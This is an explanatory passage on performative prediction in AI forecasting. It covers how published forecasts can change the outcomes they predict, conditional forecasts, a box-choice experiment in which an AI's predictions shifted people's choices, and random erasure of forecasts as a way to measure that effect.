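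A model that retrained on published returns might never settle on a forecast. If it forecast 11%, investors would leave and the return would be 16%. If it then forecast 16%, they would come back and the return would be 11%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a similar example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many cases, and distancing always prevents them. No single probability is then correct, but separate forecasts for what happens with distancing and without it can both be correct.

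AI forecasters may be worse at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A model asked to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer would also face a conditional question.

No published study appears to have measured whether a public AI forecast changed an event. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some customers use it when they trade. His company sells forecasts, and his guess is based on how customers use them rather than on any change in prices.

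The closest measurement is a laboratory experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), in which 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, over five rounds. After each round they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and their winnings. The AI's accuracy rose significantly when it always predicted two boxes, because people changed their choices, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Predictions can therefore change the behaviour of the people they concern, at least in a small game, but the experiment didn't test how markets or governments respond.

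None of the training systems in this section uses random erasure, and as of October 2026 no published AI forecasting system appears to. One reason may be that it reduces the number of labels. If FutureWorld's forecasts were public and it trained only on a random 1% of its questions, it would get about three labels a day instead of about 320.

Erasure could also provide the missing measurement of whether publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a company has 10,000 questions to which its model gives a probability of about 60%, and it hides a random 1,000 of the forecasts from everyone. If publication has no effect, the share of events that happen should be about the same in both groups. The difference would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the company could detect a five-point effect but would probably miss a one-point effect. Its own traders would also have to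 ignore the hidden forecasts, or the market could react to them.
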